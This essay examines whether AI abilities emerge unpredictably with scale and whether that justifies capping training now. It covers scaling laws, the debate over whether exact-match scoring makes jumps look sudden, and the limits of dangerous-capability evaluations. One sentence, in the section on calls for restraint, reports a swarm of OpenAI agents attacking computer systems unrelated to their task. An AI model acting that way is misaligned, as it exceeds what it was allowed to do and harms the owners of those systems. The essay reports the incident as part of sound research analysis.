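# Do AI capabilities emerge unpredictably with scale, and does that justify capping training now?

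## The argument for a cap, and what it assumes

A training cap is a limit on how large an AI training run may be. Campaign groups and some researchers want governments or companies to impose one now on the largest language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Models gain abilities as developers train them at larger scale, which can mean more arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP), more adjustable values in the model (its parameters), or more data. One common reason given for a cap is that nobody can predict at what scale a model will gain a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or hacking without human guidance.

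### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

Developers make a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. At the start of pretraining, the model is a mathematical function full of random numbers. It receives text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a good deal of programming, none of which anyone put in by hand. An explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers choose the learning procedure. They find out what the model can do once it has been trained.

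*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are the same task, because anyone who can predict a text well can also store it in fewer bits. According to Pachocki, most of the other techniques in a modern AI system harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

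$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of 0. If it gave the right token one half every time, the loss would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and at one tenth it would be about 2.3. Lower is better. Developers compute the figure on text that the model has not seen, so that memorizing the training data doesn't help. OpenAI reports the same quantity under the name log-perplexity; perplexity itself is $e^L$, which comes to 2 and 10 in the two examples and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect guessing.

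Loss falls with scale along a smooth curve, and a formula for such a curve is a scaling law. A typical one has the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that developers fit to small runs. Suppose (the figures are invented) that runs of $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP end at losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64, and that the floor is 1.00. The part above the floor is then 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64: it shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. Two more steps give 0.41, so the developer can forecast a loss of 1.41 for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, a hundred times larger than anything tried so far.

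Researchers only partly understand why scaling laws predict loss so well. They found the pattern by experiment, and theories to explain it came later. Part of the reason is that loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions about every subject people write about, so no single skill can change it much. A scaling law also holds only for a given training recipe. New algorithms or better data shift the whole curve, so loss can fall faster from year to year without contradicting the scaling law. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

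Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It is now mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training, so a model's abilities can grow a great deal while its loss hardly changes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although almost three years separate them. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer.

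### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Pretraining loss falls predictably with scale.
2. Specific abilities do not follow predictably from loss.
3. Some of those abilities are dangerous.
4. Developers can find the point where a dangerous ability appears only by training past it.
5. So governments or developers should cap training now.

Premise 1 is included partly to answer people who cite scaling laws as proof that AI progress is orderly. An advocate of a cap can accept the scaling laws entirely and still argue that capabilities are unpredictable. In the invented example, the developer knows that the large run will end at a loss of 1.41 and can budget for it, but has no formula for predicting what a model with that loss can do.

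Premise 2 builds on the fact that loss is an average. A drop of 0.1 could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation throughout the text, or from a large improvement on the few passages where the next token depends on a correct calculation. Models generally get better at many tasks as their loss falls, but performance on a downstream task (a specific test of skill, such as arithmetic or coding) is choppier than loss, as CSET puts it. The premise is only about specific abilities, and nobody in this dispute denies that lower loss means a more capable model overall.

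Few people dispute premise 3. CSET gives the example of a model that, at some scale, becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which says that forecasting fails, so developers can find out what a model can do only by training it. The premise also implies that this is too late, because a developer who discovers that a finished model can design a pathogen already has a dangerous model that somebody might steal. Ordinary safety testing depends on the opposite assumption. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators identify a harmless or half-formed ability that would precede the dangerous one, design tasks that require it, try hard to get the model to do them, and stop development or deployment if it succeeds. This works only if the gap between the precursor and the full ability, in time and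 in compute, is wide enough for evaluators to notice and act. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), notes that many arguments that a system is safe also depend on the assumption that a model which does not show an ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. Someone who accepts premise 4 has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

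The argument is also missing a step between 4 and 5. The premises don't include how likely harm is, so they would apply equally at any scale, including that of the weak models of 2019. To justify a cap now, a person must also believe that the risks of the next increase in scale outweigh its benefits.

### Who has made the argument

The best-known text arguing for a cap is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. On 22 March 2023 the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has since collected more than 31,000 signatures. It refers to unpredictability twice, describing AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control" and calling for a step back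 from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". But most of the letter is about propaganda, the automation of jobs, the loss of control over civilization, and the lack of planning to match the stakes. Its central demand puts the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Someone could hold that view even about a technology whose properties were all known in advance.

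A week after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which addressed what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The institute replied that most researchers regard total training compute as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is consistent with the word "unpredictable", because under premises 1 and 2 compute is a fair guide to how capable a model will be in general but a poor guide to which particular things it will be able to do.

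PauseAI, a campaign group that formed around the same demand, uses unpredictability to choose the type of cap. *Mitigating pause failures*, on the group's site, says that a limit on abilities would be tricky to enforce because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Limits on parameters and operations are easier to enforce because a developer can count both beforehand, and the group's October 2024 proposal includes thresholds for each. The proposal would also forbid the release of models with dangerous abilities, but it adds that testing alone is not enough (PauseAI, 2024).

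*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its main argument is the risk of misalignment, since developers do not know how to give such a system goals that are compatible with human survival. It uses unpredictability only to justify where it sets the training limit, which is low because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels" and too high a limit could be disastrous. The case for a halt would stand without this uncertainty, though the particular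 threshold would lose much of its support.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, has more than 130,000 signatures and doesn't mention unpredictability. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have since introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, according to the newsletter *AI #185*.

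The argument appears in its pure form mostly in shorter, more combative writing. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Mikhail Samin prefers an international moratorium on every training run that "could stumble on something that might kill everyone" to rules based on tests of finished models. Samin reasons that if a model is smart enough, people will die before anyone writes up the test results. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* similarly defends a pause on the grounds that it is very hard to predict which systems will threaten human existence, and that a compute threshold that is very probably safe today may not stay safe as algorithms improve.

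In a November 2026 OpenAI essay, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Manheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). The essay proposes limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Manheim thinks this is too little and writes that, given the uncertainty and the size of the risk, the right place to start is a full stop of all training until there are agreed rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stated premise 2 bluntly in response to the essay's graph, saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on its loss axis (quoted in Don't Worry About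 the Vase).

People can accept that premise and still not want a cap now. *Coordinated Pausing* accepts that new and possibly dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably as developers scale models up. It recommends that developers test for these abilities and that, each time a model fails, its developer and others pause. *We're not ready* comes closer to supporting a cap. Its author thinks that training even slightly bigger models adds to the risk, partly because later post-training could make a stolen model more dangerous than it first appeared. But he or she worries that a campaign for a pause now would produce a partial one that binds only some countries.

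By 2026 some prominent calls for restraint had little to do with emergence, and would hold even if researchers could forecast every ability precisely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because in one incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting training, and that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build the systems. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026),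 who works at Anthropic but writes independently, starts from the fact that safety research takes time. Carlsmith argues above all for acquiring the ability to stop, in case stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

The word has at least four meanings, which call for different evidence, and the texts above do not all use the same one.

**Sharpness** is how small an increase in scale it takes for an ability to go from nearly absent to reliable. Three-digit addition is a common example. Language models could hardly do it until they reached a certain size, when, according to CSET, their scores jumped. Researchers disagree about what the jump consists of.

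**Location** is the scale or loss at which the ability appears. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has run forecasting contests for real money that give some idea of how well experts judge it. CSET reports that in 2021 the forecasters dramatically underestimated how well models would do on certain tests a year later, but that their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. The contests asked about dates, so forecasters had to predict how large a model somebody would train by the next summer as well as location in the strict sense, which is what a model of that size can do.

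**Kind** is the question of which abilities appear, including ones nobody thought to test for. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute recalls, researchers showed that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could generate novel biochemical weapons instead. Testing the quality of such a model's medicines would not reveal that ability. The surprise came from a change of use, not from scale, but Pachocki's remark about the next loss window raises the same worry about scale.

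**Detection** is the problem of whether tests reveal the abilities an existing model has. Some time after the first large models came out, researchers found that asking a model to "think step by step" made it much better at mathematics with no further training. Every earlier test had understated what those models could do. CSET makes the general point that tests can show that a model has an ability but can hardly ever show that it lacks one. Testing can also be slow. Researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan a biological attack. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* adds that test results are hard to replicate, and that experts have little else to rely on because they poorly understand the models' inner workings.

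The word "emergence" is used for more than one of these. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the Google-led paper that popularized the term in 2022, defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and held that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. That is a claim about location, but readers also took it as a claim about sharpness, with some reason, since the paper excluded abilities that grow gradually.

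But how abruptly an ability appears is independent of whether anyone can predict the scale at which it appears. Water freezes abruptly, at a temperature anyone can look up. Conversely, suppose that a model's success at finding flaws in software climbs gradually from 5 to 60 per cent as training compute grows a thousandfold. If nobody could have said beforehand whether the climb would begin at $10^{23}$ or at $10^{27}$ FLOP, the ability still took everyone by surprise. Predicting which ability will appear is also separate from predicting the scale. Pachocki gives a range of loss but cannot name the abilities, whereas people who worried about AI hacking had named the ability long before they could say at what scale it would come. Even when both predictions are correct, testers can fail to detect the ability because they used the wrong prompt.

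The argument for capping training now assumes that nobody knows the loss at which a dangerous ability will begin. If developers could forecast that loss within known limits of error, they could set the cap just short of it and keep training until they reached the cap. Pachocki proposes roughly this.

Unpredictable location alone does not justify a cap. *Declare and Justify* describes how a developer without a forecast can still proceed in small steps, check for early signs of an ability after each one, and stop when they appear. This works only if the ability arrives gradually enough to leave time between the first signs and the full ability, the developer is looking for the right ability, and the tests reveal it. The procedure fails if any of these conditions is not met, so the argument for a cap needs location to be unpredictable and at least one problem with sharpness, kind or detection.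 Advocates of a pause often describe a train heading for a cliff in fog. The argument depends more on the fog than on the cliff, because a long slope would support it equally well if the passengers could not tell they were already on it.

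## Sudden jumps on benchmarks, and whether scoring creates them

CSET's example of three-digit addition comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this curve with two others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30 per cent at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 per cent at 280 billion. The share of a Google model's programs that solved the assigned problem rose from 6 per cent at 68 billion parameters to 13 per cent at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

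Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, contrasted these jumps with the smooth fall in loss. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day's weather. The abilities in their examples were harmless, but they warned that a harmful one might appear the same way.

### The catalogue of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such curves, in which performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's performance began to rise at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while that of LaMDA, a family of Google models, did so only at about $10^{23}$. The paper also includes techniques that work only on large models. For example, asking LaMDA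 to write out its intermediate steps didn't help it with mathematical word problems until about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

Many of the examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of them by hand. By their lists, 67 were emergent, 58 improved smoothly, 45 were too hard for every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups. They looked for a type of task that tended to jump and found no clear pattern. Analogical reasoning and emotional understanding had high shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic, the original example, had a fairly low share. So an evaluator in 2022 could not have predicted from the subject matter which abilities would jump next.

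One of their cases shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But scaling up turned out to be enough, because Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and eight times the compute.

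### What the curves cannot show

Each point on these curves is a separate model, and large models are so expensive that there are few points. Wei's data include four sizes of Gopher. The largest two had 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger took 43 times as much compute to train. Nobody knows what a Gopher with 50 billion parameters would have scored on MMLU, and the score might have climbed steadily between those sizes. The two largest GPT-3 models differed by a factor of 14 in compute, and the two largest models in Chinchilla, another DeepMind family, differed by a factor of 66.

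Jason Wei answered this objection a year later in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that improvement might well look smooth if someone trained enough intermediate sizes, but the flat stretch before it would still give no clue to where the rise begins. That is a reasonable answer, though he gives up the claim that the rise is sharp and defends only the claim that its starting point is unpredictable. Wei also addressed the complaint that a logarithmic axis creates the jumps. GPT-3's arithmetic curve still spikes between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis, and developers increase model sizes by multiples anyway.

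Researchers also usually trained only one model of each size. Later experiments found that one model can master a task that another never learns, even when the two differ only in their random starting numbers. A single curve therefore can't distinguish chance from an effect of scale.

Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data may explain this, since PaLM's training text contained more code and more languages. They state that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. A regulator who used GPT-3's curves to set a safe compute limit would therefore have set it too high for PaLM.

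The prompts may matter as well. Most of the tests gave the model a few worked examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks and four model families. Without the worked examples, only two tasks, which tested memory and grammar, showed any emergence. Perhaps one general skill, learning from examples in the prompt, grew with scale and showed up as dozens of separate abilities. Berti and colleagues doubt that the result still applies to newer models, which reason much better.

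### How exact match turns a slope into a jump

The best-known challenge to emergence concerns how benchmarks are scored. The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that some jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned that observation into a mathematical model and tested it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

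Suppose that a model's loss per token on the answers to some test falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. By the definition of loss, the probability that the model gives to the right token is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly. Now suppose that a correct answer is $L$ tokens long and that the examiner uses exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. If success on one token doesn't depend on success on the others, the probabilities multiply:

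$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

An examiner could instead give partial credit for each correct token, for an average score of $Lp$. For a ten-token answer, the two scores compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Right tokens out of 10, on average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
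| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.50 to 0.80 has learned a great deal, but its exact-match score rises only from almost nothing to 11 per cent. The next improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds an average of one and a half correct tokens per answer but raises the exact-match score by 49 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the exact-match scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

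Small test sets make this worse. At a token probability of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand entirely right. It will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions, and the examiner will record the ability as absent.

Multiple-choice questions need another explanation, because the answer is a single choice. A model scores 1 if it gives its highest probability to the right option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right option rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while its closest rival slips from 0.26 to 0.25. The model has hardly changed, but its score on the question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which the benchmark measures the probability that a continuous score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so a gradual rise in $Z$ can look like a sudden jump. But a benchmark averages over many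 questions, and the average jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same scale.

The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but use it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. If a model that gets one digit right tends to get the others right too, exact-match accuracy will be higher than $p^L$ and will rise less steeply. The second assumption, that loss falls smoothly on the particular task, matters more. Scaling laws support it only for an average over all kinds of text, and Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that performance on a narrow task can change abruptly while that average still falls smoothly. The derivation therefore shows that smooth improvement can look like a jump, but it takes experiments to find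 out whether improvement on real tasks is smooth.

### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, including its instruction-following variants, at the four publicly available sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. Under token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to change, add or remove to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated many more test questions, and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

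This is good evidence that exact match exaggerates jumps, but four models are too few to establish a smooth curve. The largest two differ in size by a factor of 26, so this side of the dispute is missing intermediate sizes too. If a three-digit sum requires three independent digits, the same formula converts the scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent that Ganguli and colleagues reported into per-digit success of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The tenfold rise at the end becomes a doubling, but that is still a large change between neighbouring models, from getting most digits wrong to getting nearly all of them right.

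For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real change in the models should appear under any sensible score, so a jump that depends on the choice of score is likely an artifact. They looked for jumps using an emergence score, which is essentially the difference between a model family's best and worst results divided by the typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. The jumps LaMDA had shown under multiple-choice grading disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability assigned to the right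 answer.

The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since popular metrics will account for most examples of any pattern. The LaMDA comparison is more convincing because it keeps the models and tasks fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few results would look like sudden jumps by chance, because BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

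In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These results show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but they are not evidence that any particular jump in a language model arose that way.

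Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further in an article, announcing that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". The experiments don't support that, because Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how changing the score would affect the results of existing models, not what a larger model would be able to do.

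### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reason was that some jumps seemed to persist when the metric changed. Wei and colleagues had checked three BIG-Bench tasks with every available metric, including several that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer. Performance rose sharply at the same scale under all of the metrics.

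That evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare sequences of words, and an answer that lacks any matching run of four words can get a BLEU score of zero even if every word in it is right. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both scores dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5 to 10 per cent, so partial credit does not guarantee a smooth metric. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as further evidence of real emergence, but that jump was also measured in BLEU.

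Loss is a better test, and Wei gives one good example. On a task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, LaMDA's loss has a large kink at the scale where its score starts to rise sharply. A kink is a change of slope, so it is less dramatic than a jump, but exact-match scoring cannot have caused it. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found sharp transitions in loss as they varied the model's size. Du and colleagues saw jumps under the Brier score too, at particular values of pretraining loss.

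Baherwani, Chen and colleagues reported more direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They studied Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that it had already seen once in the prompt. They tracked the probability of the single correct token, so the score did not multiply probabilities across a long answer or depend on a threshold. The probability stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Some small models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

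This contradicts the idea that $p$ always rises smoothly and only the scoring is sharp. But it does not support the original claim either, because the jumps happened during training, not between model sizes. Averaged over runs, larger models learned earlier and more often. The models were also tiny, and each test used a single prompt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result in a small model, where several continuous measures of its output changed abruptly at the same point in training.

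Another objection from Berti and colleagues concerns the mirage paper's use of edit distance. If a model answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724, the edit distance is only one token, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. That is a fair reason not to measure arithmetic ability by edit distance, but Schaeffer and colleagues used it to test whether the outputs changed gradually, and it is suitable for that. Berti and colleagues also object that a logarithmic vertical axis hides the size of the final rise, from about 10 per cent to nearly 100. The rise is real, but the formula $p^L$ predicts it.

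Berti and colleagues make a better point about the emergence score. They would count any case above 20 as emergent, but say Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100. They give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Almost anyone would call that a jump, but dividing the range (85) by the median step (10) gives an emergence score of 8.5, which is below even the looser threshold. With so few models in most families, the statistic could easily have missed real jumps.

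### Smoothness found afterwards

Another reply is to accept that a smooth curve underlies the jump but question its usefulness. When Wei wrote the blog post, there was no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth score on small models to predict a large model's exact-match score. Wei considered this the important open question, because a smooth score that gave advance warning would be very valuable whether or not people called the ability emergent.

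The 2022 paper gives a reason to doubt that scoring fully explains the jumps. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even at model sizes where the usual score was still at chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the models were giving higher probabilities to both right and wrong options. The two separated only at a certain scale, which was also where the score rose. Before that point, the improving loss reflected less extreme probabilities in general and contained little information about whether the model could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Extrapolating the smooth loss curve alone would therefore not have shown where the ability would begin.

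Where answers are long and loss on the task falls smoothly, researchers can forecast exact match with the formula $p^L$ by measuring the token probability on small models, extending the trend, and raising the result to the power $L$. But raising it to a power magnifies small errors. If the forecast token probability for a large model is 0.95, give or take 0.02, exact match on a ten-token answer could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. With 100 tokens, the range is from under 0.1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent, and dependence between tokens adds an error of unknown size.

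Wei points to tasks on which performance falls over several increases in scale and then rises suddenly. No extrapolation from the decline would have predicted the rise, and Wei doubts that a different metric would help.

### Outcomes that give no partial credit

Exact-match scoring is harsh, but for many purposes it measures the right thing, even if token probabilities change smoothly with scale. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and an answer of 37 deserves no credit for being close. Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree, since they write that the best metric depends on human preferences and that they know of no study on whether people judge in an all-or-nothing way.

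The same applies to dangerous tasks. Breaking into a protected network may take twenty consecutive steps, all of which must work. A model that manages each step with probability 0.90 completes the attack 12 per cent of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 0.99, 82 per cent. Scoring the steps separately would not remove this jump, because the jump is in the harm itself, but a developer could use those scores to see that the model was getting close.

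But attackers can often try again, which makes the threshold less sharp. If each step of a ten-step task has a 0.80 chance of success, a single attempt works about one time in nine. Someone who can make ten independent attempts and recognize a success has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A human expert who repairs one bad step has a similar effect. Danger may therefore begin well before the exact-match curve rises sharply, while a test that allows only one attempt per question still shows a low score. This weakens the argument that real-world tasks are all-or-nothing, but it also means that a developer who waits for the jump before acting may act too late.

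### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about how much scoring explains sudden jumps on benchmarks. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes sharp emergence as mostly a product of nonlinear scores such as accuracy, while Berti and colleagues argue that sharp transitions do not depend on thresholded scores. The choice of metric probably accounts for some of the reported jumps but not others, since there is now experimental evidence both for jumps created by the metric and for abrupt changes in continuous quantities.

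The broadest evidence for gradual change is a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues summarize. Sun and Wang analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores on all twelve changed continuously with size, with no sharp transitions. The curves were often wavy, and gains became unpredictable beyond a certain size and turned into losses on three benchmarks. The study covers far more models than the four Gophers of 2022, but a leaderboard mixes families with different data and training methods. If each family jumped at its own size, the pooled curve would still slope gently, so the result is better evidence about the field as a whole than about what a single developer will see when it scales up its own recipe.

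*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that both sides are wrong to look for emergence in the shape of benchmark curves. On the paper's account, emergence in physics means that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description of it becomes possible. For example, engineers can describe a liquid by its pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden. To show that an ability is emergent in a language model, researchers would have to find a compact internal mechanism that explains it, which a benchmark curve can't provide. This definition is closer to the older scientific use of the word, but it doesn't help a developer predict the scale at which an ability will appear, because an ability could be emergent in this sense and still arrive gradually at a scale that everyone expected.

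The standard of evidence has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers try a continuous score, separate easy from hard questions, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look inside the model for something that changes before the visible jump. Few of the original cases have been tested this way. Berti and colleagues, who also want evidence of an internal mechanism, note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested for one. This last check is harder for the abilities that matter most for safety. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful forecasts in small models but concedes that most of these abilities have no known precursor to look for.

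## Theory and controlled experiments on sudden learning

An average can fall smoothly even if each part of it changes abruptly. If a thousand shops close on scattered days over ten years, the number of open shops declines steadily, even though each shop closes in a single day. Pretraining loss may fall smoothly for the same reason. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this idea and tested it on models small enough to train hundreds of times or analyze internally.

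### How many small steps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. Recalling a particular fact is one, and carrying out a particular algorithm is another. A model either has a skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful skills first, because those reduce the average loss most. Finally, the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, so that skill number $k$ on the list helps with a fraction

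$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions. Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1.

Suppose that loss on the predictions that need a skill is $b$ before the model learns it and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

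This has the form of a scaling law, with a floor of $a$ plus a term that shrinks as a power of $n$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$, $b = 3$ and $a = 1$, then $p_k$ is about $0.61/k^2$.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Part above the floor | Further fall when the model learns one more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.116 | 0.116 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 1.059 | 0.059 | 0.0028 |
| 40 | 1.030 | 0.030 | 0.0007 |
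| 80 | 1.015 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

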